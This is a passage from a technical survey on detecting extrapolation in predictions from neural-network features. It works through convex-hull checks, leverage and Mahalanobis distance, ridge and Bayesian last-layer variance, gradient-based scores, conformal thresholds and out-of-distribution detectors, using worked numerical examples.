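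Schrodt also pointed out that a point in a hole inside the hull can be farther from the data than a point just outside it. King and Zeng replied that they had already said this, and that such holes make up a trivially small fraction of the space of possible counterfactuals. But that space extends indefinitely in every direction, so almost any bounded region is a small fraction of it. The practical question is how many of the points people actually ask about fall into holes.

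Sambanis and Michaelides (2008) raised a more serious objection in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*. In their simulations, both diagnostics often indicated extrapolation when the data carried no such risk. The problem worsened as the number of examples fell relative to the number of variables. They concluded that the diagnostics are too strict for many of the data sets that political scientists use.

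King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, responded that their critics had judged the diagnostics against the population that produced the data, when they should have used the data themselves. Suppose a variable has the observed values 0, 1 and 3. If it follows a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero up, 200 is within its support, but nobody should trust a prediction there. They also reran the simulation and measured how far each point was from its closest match in the comparison group. This distance grew with fewer examples and more variables, so in their view the hull check correctly indicated that the data were thin. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals gives ten billion combinations, and a thousand examples leave nearly all of them empty.

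The two sides are answering different questions. Sambanis and Michaelides are right to count the extra flags as errors if the goal is to detect whether a new entity comes from a different distribution than the reference set. The flags may be justified, however, when the goal is to find out how much a prediction relies on the form of the model. The same conflict arose with P, which passed the F test even though its prediction had a high variance. The drawback of King and Zeng's defense is that if sparse data put nearly every point outside the hull, the check can no longer distinguish an unusual entity from an ordinary one.

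### Why nearly every point is outside

A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the reference points in even one direction, and more features mean more directions in which that can happen. An obvious direction to check is the one from the center of the data to the point.

Suppose that the k features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A new point is then typically about √k from the center. The positions of the n reference points along the line from the center to the new point follow a standard normal distribution, so the expected number of reference points beyond it is n times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √k. With a million reference points, this is about 780 for 10 features, 4 for 20 and 0.02 for 30. When the expected number is far below 1, the new point is almost certainly outside the hull. With 100 features, it would take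 about 10²³ reference points to expect one beyond the new point.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun cite a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread uniformly through a ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point is inside the hull of n others approaches 1 as k grows if n is above

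2^(k/2) / k

and approaches 0 if n is below it. For 100 features the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

This statement of the theorem makes the hull check look more useful than it is. Bárány and Füredi's result is about whether every point in the sample is a corner of the hull. Above the threshold, at least one point is probably inside the hull of the others, but a typical new point is still outside. In a ball of radius 1 with 100 dimensions, half the volume is beyond a radius of 0.993, because volume is proportional to the hundredth power of the radius. A new point that far out can be inside the hull only if some reference point lies in the cap of the ball beyond it, and the cap contains less than 10⁻⁹³ of the volume. Ten trillion reference points are far too few to make that likely. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

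They also tested real images. The largest data set was ImageNet, with about a million training images and 100,000 test images. They computed 512 features for each image with ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Adding features can only move points out of the hull, so the share should be no higher than 1% with all 512.

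These shares are about what we would expect from the calculation for normal data. Balestriero and colleagues remark that the features behave more like normal data than the original pixels do. They repeated the test with an untrained ResNet-18, whose weights were still random, and the shares were nearly the same, at 91%, 30% and 3%. The percentages therefore seem to depend mostly on the number of images and features, and very little on how well the network represents the images.

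The dimension that matters for a hull check is that of the smallest flat slice containing all the data, which can be lower than the length of the vector. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues placed normally distributed data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, and the size of the larger space did not affect how many points were needed for new points to fall inside the hull. When they used a one-dimensional curve that bends through every dimension, the number needed rose exponentially with the dimension of the space. Curvature matters even on a circle, where a single number gives each point's position but every point is outside the hull of the others.

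A hull check on the full representation is useless for a relation map. A few hundred reference entities in a space of several thousand dimensions have a hull with no volume, so practically any new entity will be outside it. The check would flag an ordinary French city as reliably as a misspelled name.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's networks almost always extrapolate. Because these networks still perform well, the researchers also conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes.

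### Interpolation in fewer dimensions

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) accepts that new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data but disputes that the networks are extrapolating. A layer's features may lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, in which case interpolation should be judged by position on that surface. Suppose that inputs vary along a single line and two neurons respond to them, each most strongly at a different place. An input halfway between two training inputs is an interpolation. But the two neurons' responses trace a curve as the input varies, and the new input's position on that curve is outside the hull of the two training positions, which is the straight segment between them.

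To find the underlying dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several networks to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST and the photographs in CIFAR-10. Each network's last hidden layer had 128 features. A second network, called an autoencoder, learned to compress these features into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstructed features replaced the originals in the classifier, whose weights stayed the same. If accuracy did not drop, the compressed version had kept everything the classifier needed. On artificial data with a known number of dimensions, the method recovered the right number.

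Four to eight dimensions were enough to match the original accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In these compressed spaces, the great majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images, compared with about half in 16 dimensions.

These shares, too, are close to what the number of dimensions alone implies. With 50,000 normally distributed reference points, the expected number beyond a typical new point is about 120 in 8 dimensions and 1.6 in 16, so it makes sense that most test images are inside the hull in 8 dimensions and only about half in 16. It is more informative that so few dimensions are enough, but the task partly explains this. The final layer turns the 128 features into ten class scores, and only the nine differences between those scores affect the predicted probabilities, so at most nine dimensions of the features can matter for the answer. A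 language model's representation of a city has to support many relations and thousands of possible answers, so it may not compress nearly as far.

Compression can also hide unfamiliar inputs. The autoencoder assigns every input a position in the compressed space, even one whose features are far from the surface it has learned, and discards whatever doesn't fit. Such an input could end up well inside the hull. Detecting Ord's hyperpolation, in which a point leaves the slice of space that contains the data, would then also require checking how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the input. Neither Bonnasse-Gahot nor Balestriero and colleagues tested this, because both used ordinary test images from the same collections as the training images.

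Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether hull membership predicts errors, using the 16-dimensional space because it had enough images both inside and outside the hull. A logistic regression used three predictors of whether the classifier labeled a test image correctly: the image's distance to the nearest training image, whether it was inside the hull, and the interaction of the two. Distance contributed most, and images closer to the training set were more likely to be labeled correctly whether they were inside or outside the hull. The effect of membership was not reliable across networks and data sets. The distance result also had exceptions for some distance measures on the simpler CIFAR-10 networks, which performed poorly anyway.

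The two papers therefore agree that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right, which is the most important point for a diagnostic. Balestriero and colleagues infer this from the success of networks whose test points are nearly all outside the hull, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot measured it directly. Their disagreement over whether networks interpolate is largely about which space to use.

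Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly argues that both accounts are probably right: most predictions are close to interpolation on the curved surface but are extrapolation by the hull definition. Freeborn adds that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond the surface. He describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return the number it was given. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Whether this was extrapolation depends on how the numbers are encoded. If each is encoded as a single number, 5 is between 4 and 6 and so inside their hull. In binary, 5 is outside the hull of any set of even numbers, because it ends in 1 and they all end in 0.

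### The Christoffel function

The Christoffel function can follow a support shaped like a ring or a crescent, whereas the ellipse of constant leverage and the convex hull both cover gaps in the data. It is defined using the polynomials in the features, up to a chosen degree m, that equal 1 at a new point x. Its value at x is the smallest average that the square of such a polynomial can have over the reference set. This value is fairly large when x is surrounded by reference points, because a polynomial that equals 1 at x can't be close to zero at all of them. It is smaller when x is well away from the data, because the polynomial can then be nearly zero at every reference point.

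Grivet, Henrion and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable anomaly detection via a univariate Christoffel function*, give the reciprocal of the function as

1/Λ(x) = v(x)'M⁻¹v(x)

where v(x) lists every product of powers of the features up to degree m, beginning with the constant 1, and M is the average of v(xᵢ)v(xᵢ)' over the reference set. For degree 1, v(x) is the row that a new point has in a linear regression and M is X'X/n, so the formula gives n times the leverage. Beckermann, Putinar and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbations of Christoffel-Darboux Kernels. I*, express the same fact as 1 plus the squared Mahalanobis distance, with n instead of n − 1 in the covariance. Higher degrees give the leverage of a regression that includes squares, products and higher powers of the features.

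Suppose four reference entities have a single feature, with values −3, −2, 2 and 3, and a new entity has the value 0. The new entity is inside the convex hull, and its leverage in a linear regression is 0.25, the lowest possible. Adding a squared term is enough to detect the gap between −2 and 2, because the new entity's leverage rises to 1.94, while the highest among the reference entities is 0.85.

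As the degree increases, the reciprocal of the Christoffel function grows at least exponentially at a point outside the support but no faster than a polynomial at a point in its interior. A high enough degree therefore separates the two, whatever the shape of the support. *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in data analysis* (2017) gives a rule for choosing the threshold so that the accepted region approaches the support as the degree increases. This result assumes that M is averaged over the whole underlying distribution, not a sample. The paper also shows that, for any fixed degree, the function computed from a sample approaches that of the distribution as the sample grows, but it does not bound the difference for a finite sample.

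The main obstacle is the size of M, which has one row for each product of powers. With 100 features, M has 5,151 rows at degree 2 and about 4.6 million at degree 4. With 4,096 features, it has 8.4 million rows at degree 2. M also has no inverse unless there are at least as many reference examples as rows.

Grivet and colleagues avoid this by reducing the data to distances. For each new point, they compute its squared distance to every reference point and evaluate the one-variable Christoffel function of these distances at zero. If the new point is in a gap, all the distances are well above zero, so zero is outside their support. M now has only m + 1 rows, where m is usually 6 to 8, but they have to compute a new M for each point tested.

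In a comparison with 14 other methods on the 47 data sets of ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, this method consistently had the best average precision, which measures how well a score ranks anomalies above ordinary points. But the method uses Euclidean distance, so unlike leverage, its score can change when a single feature is rescaled, and it doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

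## How are leverage and distance computed on a network's features?

A relation such as "capital of" may have only 300 known examples, while a language model represents each one with 4,096 features. The regression has more coefficients than examples, so neither X'X nor the covariance matrix C has an inverse. Every practical version of leverage or Mahalanobis distance replaces the inverse with something computable, and the choice of replacement largely determines which entities look remote.

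### Outside the span of the data

Any 300 points lie in a flat subspace of at most 299 dimensions. A new entity usually lies outside this subspace, and the reference entities provide no information about how the answer changes in directions that point out of it.

Adding a third feature to the six-point example shows the problem. Suppose this feature is 0 for all six reference entities, perhaps because it is the output of a neuron that none of them activates. It is also 0 for P, Q, R and S, but a new entity, U, is at (0, 0, 3).

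The simplest replacement is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts X'X in the directions that the data cover and returns zero in the others. It gives U a leverage of 0.17, the same as S, which is in the middle of the data, and would still do so if U's third feature were 3,000.

The effect is severe at realistic sizes. With 300 reference entities and 4,096 independent, normally distributed features, only about 7% of an ordinary new entity's squared distance from the mean lies inside the slice. The pseudo-inverse leaves out the other 93% and gives a leverage of about 0.08. Each reference entity has a leverage of exactly 1, because a map with this many coefficients fits every known answer exactly. The rule that flags points above the largest training leverage would therefore hardly ever flag anything.

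### Ridge, shrinkage and principal components

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, usually leaving out the constant term. Let z be the new point minus the mean of the reference set, and Z the matrix of reference points with the same mean subtracted. Ridge leverage is

h_λ(x) = 1/n + z'(Z'Z + λI)⁻¹z

The inverse exists for any λ above zero. Written in terms of the principal components, the formula becomes

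h_λ(x) = 1/n + Σ zⱼ² / (sⱼ + λ)

where zⱼ is the new point's position along component j and sⱼ is the sum of the squared positions of the reference points. In the example, s is 54 along the band, 2 across it and 0 along the third feature. U's leverage is therefore 1/6 + 9/λ.

| New entity | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 100 | First component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, in the middle | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
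| P, off the band | 4.17 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Q, beyond the end | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| U, off the slice | 0.17 | 9.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

With λ = 1, ridge leverage correctly ranks U as the most remote. With λ = 100, the penalty outweighs the differences between the components, so the score is close to plain distance from the mean. P then ranks below Q, although P is the point that breaks the correlation. Their order switches at a λ of about 15. A large penalty therefore masks hidden extrapolation. A small penalty makes the score outside the slice almost arbitrary, because the score there is inversely proportional to λ and the reference set contains no evidence about that direction.

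Ridge leverage also no longer equals the variance of the prediction divided by the noise variance. Ridge regression sets the coefficient of the third feature to zero whatever the known answers are, so noise in those answers can't affect that coefficient. The variance of the prediction at U is only a sixth of the noise variance, but the prediction may be biased because the true coefficient may not be zero.

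Covariance shrinkage is the same remedy applied to Mahalanobis distance. It replaces C with (1 − a)C + avI, where v is the average variance of the features and a is between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the formula for d² gives

d² = (n − 1)/(1 − a) × (h_λ − 1/n), with λ = (n − 1)av/(1 − a)

so the shrunken distance ranks points exactly as ridge leverage does. An equal mix, a = 0.5, corresponds to a λ of 18.7 in the three-feature example, which is already enough to rank Q above P. Ash and colleagues' regularized T² keeps each feature's own variance, which amounts to standardizing the features before applying ridge.

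Another option is to keep only the principal components with the most variance and compute ordinary leverage on those. In the example, the first component accounts for 96% of the variance, but P's whole deviation is in the other components, so dropping them reduces its leverage to the minimum. If the relation map also uses only the first component, this leverage correctly reflects the noise in the prediction, but it doesn't show that P breaks a pattern that all six reference entities follow. The length of the discarded part can serve as a separate score. It is 2.83 for P and at most 0.71 for the reference entities.

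How well such a score works depends heavily on the network. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tested orthonormal certificates, which measure a new point's length in roughly the directions where the training features vary least. They trained image classifiers on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.79 with a network that was 94% accurate on the familiar classes, but 0.22 with a simpler network that was 82% accurate, so the house numbers usually scored as more ordinary than the familiar images with the simpler network. When the unfamiliar inputs were the other five CIFAR-10 classes, the score was near chance with both networks.

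### The Bayesian last layer

The ridge penalty has a natural interpretation in a Bayesian last layer, which treats the weights of a network's final linear layer as uncertain and all earlier weights as known. A linear relation map on a frozen representation has the same structure.

Suppose that, before seeing any answers, each coefficient has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and that the noise in the answers has variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the coefficients' probability given the data is, apart from a constant,

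−‖y − Xβ‖²/(2σ²) − ‖β‖²/(2σ_w²)

This is quadratic in β, so the coefficients still have a normal distribution. The inverse of their covariance matrix is minus the matrix of second derivatives, X'X/σ² + I/σ_w². The variance of the prediction at x is then

x'(X'X/σ² + I/σ_w²)⁻¹x = σ² h_λ(x), with λ = σ²/σ_w²

provided that the constant term has a flat prior, which leaves it unpenalized. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, give the standard form, which adds the noise variance when the aim is to predict an observed answer.

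The variance of a Bayesian last layer is therefore the ridge leverage times the noise variance. At U it is σ²/6 + 9σ_w². The second term is the prior variance of the third coefficient, σ_w², times the square of U's third feature. This term includes the uncertainty about that coefficient that the variance of the ridge prediction left out, but the amount of uncertainty comes entirely from the prior.

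### Leverage as a softened hull check

The hull check looks for non-negative weights on the reference points that sum to 1 and reproduce the new point exactly. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, relax it into a cost:

minimize Σ νᵢ² + γ‖e‖² such that Σ νᵢxᵢ + e = x and Σ νᵢ = 1

The weights νᵢ may now be negative, but large weights are penalized. The vector e is the part of x that the weighted sum fails to reproduce, and γ sets the penalty on it. Fiedler and Lucia call the minimum the affine cost and prove that, for γ = 1/λ, it equals the variance of the Bayesian last layer divided by the noise variance, which is the ridge leverage.

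For the proof, let u be the vector containing the weights and √γ times e. Minimizing the objective means finding the shortest u that satisfies the linear equations Du = b, where b is the new point's row in the regression, including the 1 for the constant. The shortest solution has squared length b'(DD')⁻¹b. DD' is X'X with 1/γ added to each diagonal entry except the constant's, which is the matrix in ridge leverage.

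When λ = 1, the smallest total penalty for P comes from weights that cover two thirds of its distance from the mean. The squares of these weights sum to 1.94. The remaining third, 0.94 units, adds its square, 0.89, which brings the total to 2.83, as in the table. For U, the weights can't cover any of the distance because every reference entity has the value 0 on the third feature. The best choice is a weight of 1/6 on each entity, which adds 0.17 to the penalty. The whole length of 3 remains and adds 9.

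The theorem also gives a simple test for points outside the hull. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 can reproduce any point in the hull exactly, and the squares of these weights sum to at most 1. A ridge leverage above 1 therefore proves that the point is outside the hull, whatever the penalty. A value below 1 doesn't establish whether the point is inside or outside. Like ordinary leverage, ridge leverage also can't detect a gap in the data.

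Fiedler and Lucia wanted a graded measure because a point just outside the convex hull may still have a trustworthy prediction. A graded measure also helps with a relation map, because it can rank new entities even though practically all of them are outside the hull in 4,096 dimensions.

### The penalty is overconfident away from the data

The usual way to choose the prior is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training answers, averaged over all possible coefficients. Fiedler and Lucia show why this can fail for γ. A weighted sum of the training points can reproduce each of them with no remainder, so increasing the penalty on remainders hardly affects the model's fit to the training data. In a small example with three training points, the marginal likelihood barely changed as γ rose above the value that maximized it, and that value made the network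 much too confident between and beyond the points.

They fix this by keeping the trained network and choosing γ again using separate validation data. In a simulation with one input and two outputs, they measured the log-predictive density, which is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the true answers. On test data, it rose from −18.14 with the original γ to −1.83 with the new one, so the typical density at a true answer was about twelve million times higher. On the training data, the log-predictive density barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. A network with uncertain weights in every layer reached −2.30 on the test data.

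The repair works only if the validation data include points with a nonzero residual. For a relation map, cities from countries already in the reference set may not be different enough to have one, so holding out whole countries would be better.

Fiedler and Lucia also recommend training the entire network by marginal likelihood, because this encourages the features to lie in a thin slice and makes departures from that slice easier to see. In their simulation, ordinary training followed by the same repair did nearly as well, at −1.95. Harrison and colleagues warn that marginal-likelihood training can make the distribution of the weights much too narrow. The choice of γ seems to matter far more than the training method, though the evidence is one small simulation.

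### Prediction rigidity

We can also arrive at the same formula by forcing a linear map's prediction at a new point to move by δ, then refitting the coefficients to minimize the sum of squared errors on the reference set. That sum rises by δ²/h. In the six-point example, the rise is 6δ² at S but only 0.24δ² at P, so the data constrain the prediction at S 25 times as strongly.

Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, call this resistance prediction rigidity. For a neural network they compute it from the last-layer features alone:

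variance = α² f'(F'F + ς²I)⁻¹f

where f holds the features of the new input, F those of the training inputs, and ς² is a small ridge penalty. The constant α² is the same for every input and has to come from calibration data.

The argument for using the last layer comes from a theory of very wide networks. After some approximations, the variance in this theory is proportional to the squared length of the part of the feature vector f that lies outside the span of the training features. The pseudo-inverse discards this part. Adding the small penalty turns the expression into ridge leverage.

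The method needs one pass through the training data to compute F'F, and each prediction then takes about as much extra computation as one more layer. Bigi and colleagues compared it with two other methods and with deep ensembles, which compare the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. They used nine standard regression data sets and scored each method by negative log-likelihood, which is better when predictions are accurate and error estimates are the right size. Deep ensembles did better than last-layer rigidity on seven data sets, often by a small margin, and worse on two. On one of these two, much of the difference probably comes from the ensemble's less accurate predictions, since its typical error was 2.09 and the single network's was 0.49.

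The estimated variances also matched the average squared errors in predicting the energies of small organic molecules and next-day maximum temperatures in Australia. In the one test outside the training distribution, Bigi and colleagues trained a network on Californian homes far from the ocean and applied it to homes near the ocean. The estimated errors were notably higher for the coastal homes and agreed well with the actual errors, even though the calibration used only inland homes. This result is encouraging for relation maps, but the test covers only one shift, in a data set with few features.

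### From last-layer features to all parameters

The last-layer formula treats all the earlier weights as known. To include them, we can use the fact that the derivative of a linear prediction with respect to its coefficients is x itself. Leverage is thus already a calculation with gradients. A network's output is not linear in its earlier weights, but for small changes from the trained values θ* it is approximately

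f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + g(x)'(θ − θ*)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to every weight. Replacing each x in the leverage formula with g(x) extends it to the whole network.

The matrix that takes the place of X'X is difficult to store because of its size. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents a method that avoids storing it. The matrix in this method is the Fisher information, which measures how much small changes in the weights alter the network's output distribution. For a regression network with a single output and noise of variance 1, the resulting score is half the ridge leverage of the gradient. To compute the score, the method starts with the squared length of g(x)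 and subtracts the parts that lie along directions common among the training gradients.

The method keeps only the directions that matter most and estimates them from random projections of the matrix, called sketches. Leaving out the other directions subtracts too little, so it can only overstate the uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the method detected out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than existing methods, with less computation.

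*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) counts a prediction as extrapolation when models that fit the training data equally well can disagree about it. The method looks for directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. In these directions, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) shows almost no curvature. Ordinary leverage would divide by that curvature, so nearly flat directions would dominate the result and could make it extremely large. The method instead removes the m directions of highest curvature from the prediction's gradient and uses the length of what remains, which gives every flat direction equal weight.

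This score's correlation with the real disagreement among 20 networks that differed only in their random seed was 0.87 on data about wine quality, 0.76 on two other data sets and 0.50 on the noisiest. In another test, 20 networks trained on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data disagreed much more beyond the ends of the data than in the gap, so a score that predicts their disagreement will also tend to miss gaps.

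If m is too low, the score includes directions that the data determine well, and if m is too high, the score omits some directions that the data don't determine well. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) mentions that classifiers have been found to have roughly one fewer steep direction than they have classes, which may help in choosing m for them.

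*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) illustrates the missing directions with a small network. The network had six hidden neurons and learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When one neuron started with a threshold of 2, no training input activated it, so its threshold never changed. Inputs above 2 activated it and produced gradients in directions absent from the training gradients, and the test loss stayed higher than when all six thresholds started at 1. Guo and colleagues detect the problem by checking whether adding test gradients to the training gradients increases the rank, the number of independent directions.

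The silent neuron is also a last-layer feature that is zero for every training input, like U's third feature, so ridge leverage on the last layer would respond to it too. In a network with far more weights than examples, the rank check has the same weakness as the hull check, because nearly every new input adds a direction. The length outside the span is therefore more useful than the rank.

### Is the last layer enough?

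Researchers have often assumed that using only the last layer sacrifices quality for speed. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* by comparing the Bayesian version of last-layer leverage with the version that uses the gradients of all the weights.

Their theory compares the marginal likelihoods of the two versions for randomly initialized networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. The last layer did worse only when the examples far outnumbered the neurons in a layer. In their experiments, training removed this disadvantage and gave the last layer the better marginal likelihood.

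The last-layer version had a better average negative log-likelihood than the full version on seven of nine regression data sets, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Neither version was consistently better on four image classification tasks. Wilson and colleagues measured how well the variance of the prediction separated wrong answers from right ones for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC was 0.84 with all the weights and 0.82 with the last layer, a difference well within the variation between runs. The full version took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, and the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes.

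Wilson and colleagues infer that a network's uncertainty comes from how it uses its features and not from the features themselves. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because both versions consider only small changes around one trained network, whereas each network in a deep ensemble learns its own features from scratch. Deep ensembles still performed best on the image tasks where it was feasible for Wilson and colleagues to run them. The evidence better supports the practical conclusion that anyone computing leverage for a relation map gains little by going beyond the representation.

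An ensemble of last layers takes little compute, but it isn't a reliable substitute for the formula. Gillis and Spadon trained 32 final layers on the same frozen features and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Such layers tend to converge to nearly the same function, so they hardly disagree. Penalizing correlations between their internal outputs raised the variance of the predictions from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble. Leverage avoids this problem because it computes the variance directly.

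### Calibrating the threshold

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold, and the leverages of the reference set are a poor guide, because each reference point helped to determine the matrix that measures it. Let A be X'X, with or without a ridge penalty, and let x be one of the reference points, with leverage h. Leaving x out turns A into A − xx'. A standard identity gives the new inverse:

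(A − xx')⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xx'A⁻¹/(1 − h)

Multiplying by x on both sides gives the leverage that the point would have as a new entity:

h + h²/(1 − h) = h/(1 − h)

This formula gave each of the six reference entities a leverage of 1.0 when it was left out, enough to break the largest-leverage rule.

The mismatch remains with large data sets if there are many features. In the earlier example of 300 reference entities with 4,096 independent features, a ridge penalty of λ = 4,096 gives each reference entity a leverage of about 0.49 and an ordinary new one about 0.96. The largest-leverage rule, which flagged almost nothing with the pseudo-inverse, would now flag every new entity. The leave-one-out formula corrects this without refitting, because it raises each reference entity's leverage to 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, the same as for a new entity.

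A safer threshold is a high quantile of the scores of known entities kept out of the fit, as in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*. A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison for a single entity. With m held-out entities, it is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1)

If the new entity comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 scores, so the probability that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution, any network and any value of λ, as long as nobody used the held-out entities to choose λ or the score.

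The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out entities, the threshold's actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a threshold could easily flag 3% or 8% of ordinary entities. With 999, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. The rate can also differ between groups, so the threshold may flag far more than 5% of ordinary small towns and less than 5% of large cities.

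When there are too few entities to set any aside, we can add the new one to the reference set, recompute all the leverages and find its rank among them. The guarantee still holds because the calculation treats every member alike. P then has the highest of the seven leverages, so its p-value is 1/7, or 0.14, the lowest possible with only six others for comparison. The F test gave P a p-value of 0.05, but that result depends on assuming that the features are normally distributed. Q gets 4/7, even though it is outside the hull.

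The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that unfamiliar entities are detected. Assigning each entity a random number would also satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Calibration also can't recover a difference that the features don't record. Unlike the calibration of α² and γ, the p-value doesn't use answers, so it can show that an entity is unusual but not that the map's answer is wrong.

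## How do modern out-of-distribution detectors work, and do they do better?

Leverage and Mahalanobis distance depend only on where the reference examples are. Most modern out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors also use what a classifier has learned, such as which examples share a label or how much higher the classifier scores one label than the others for a given input. These additions often help, but which detector works best depends on the network and the kind of unfamiliar input, and the best one often does only slightly better than a simple distance.

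Researchers designed most of these detectors for classifiers, and a relation map from cities to countries is a classifier with one label per country. In the six-point example, suppose the three lower-left reference entities, (−3, −3), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), are cities in country A and the other three are cities in country B.

### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier gives each label c a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

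z_c = w_c'x + b_c

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The simplest detector flags an input when its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_c, is low. The assumption is that a network gives lower maximum probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, as Bomatter and Gouk (2026) explain in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*.

The energy score uses the logits directly. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, describes it as the log-sum-exp of the logits. With a minus sign, so that higher values are more unusual, it is

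E = −log Σ exp(z_c) = log(max p_c) − max z_c

If every logit drops by 4, the probabilities stay the same but the energy rises by 4. Energy can therefore flag an input that offers little evidence for any label, even if one label scores much higher than the rest.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that assumes normally distributed classes with a common covariance, gives logits of −2x₁ − 2x₂ − 4 for country A and 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 for country B. S, midway between the countries, gets a probability of 0.5 for each, so MSP flags it although its leverage is the lowest possible. P also gets 0.5, but only because it happens to lie on the boundary. A new entity V, at (4, −1), is even farther off the band than P, but the logits depend only on x₁ + x₂, so V has the same logits as the reference city at (2, 1) and neither MSP nor energy can detect it. Q, beyond the end of the band, gets a probability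 of almost 1 for country B and an energy of −12, lower than that of any reference city.

Larger networks can behave in the same way. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, note that a common type of network tends to continue a linear trend outside its training region, making extreme predictions where cautious ones would be better. Their method mixes the network's prediction with a fallback that the user specifies, reducing the network's weight toward zero as the Mahalanobis distance grows. The fallback is necessary because the distance can indicate that a prediction is unreliable but can't supply a replacement.

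### Distance from a class or from neighbors

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how far an input is from the nearest class mean. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the formula, apart from a change of sign, as

d²_class = min over c of (x − μ_c)'Σ⁻¹(x − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean of class c and Σ is the covariance within classes, averaged over all of them. This is a classical distance with labels added. In the example, every reference city scores 2, while P scores 32, Q and S score 8, and R scores 0.7. Leverage and the convex hull both missed the gap around S, but the gap shows up once the labels divide the data into two groups.

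According to *Igeood* (2022), Lee and colleagues' full method computed a distance at every layer, used the pseudo-inverse when the covariance matrix had no inverse, and combined the layers' distances with weights from a logistic regression. They fitted the regression to a mixture of ordinary and OOD examples, but someone who can't foresee the unfamiliar inputs won't have those OOD examples. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes that detectors now often use only the layer just before the logits.

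Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the class-wise one:

d²_relative = d²_class − d²_global

The global distance uses one mean and covariance for all the data. The method compares two explanations of the input, that it belongs to a known class or that it is merely a typical input of some kind. With n in the denominator of both covariances, the global distance is 24 for P, 0 for S and 2 for each reference city. The relative distance is 8 for both P and S, and 0 for the reference cities.

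P and S score the same because P's displacement off the band adds 24 to both distances and cancels. The global covariance is the covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means, so the two distances can differ only in directions that help to separate the classes, and C classes have at most C − 1 such directions. V, at (4, −1), has a relative distance of 0, the same as a reference city. The limit on the number of directions matters little for an image classifier with 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, but it would matter a great deal for a relation with five possible answers.

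Both class-wise scores need several examples per answer. A relation such as "capital of" has only one city for each country, so there is no variation within classes from which to estimate Σ.

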